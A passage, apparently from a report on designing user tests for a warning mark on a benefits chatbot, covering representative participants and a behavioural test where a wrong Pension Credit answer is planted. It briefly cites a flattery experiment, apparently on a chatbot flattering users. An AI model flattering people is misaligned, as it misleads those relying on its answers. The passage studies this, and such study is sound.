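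The choice of participants matters as much as the questions. NIST calls for a sample that matches the population, including people with disabilities, and for further tests after a label launches, because what people say they would buy may differ from what they buy. A test of a benefits chatbot's mark needs people with little money, little English or little confidence with forms, who are rarely in online panels. If they misread the mark more often than graduates do, the average won't show it.

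A quiz is not enough, because people can understand a warning and still act as before, as the flattery experiment suggests. Some of Wexcombe's participants should also use Entitle and ask it two questions, one about Universal Credit and one about Pension Credit, with a wrong answer planted in the second. A good mark would leave people as willing as before to act on the Universal Credit answer and make them more likely to check the Pension Credit answer with an adviser. If they check neither answer, or both, they can repeat the 14 words but the words haven't helped them decide which answer to doubt.
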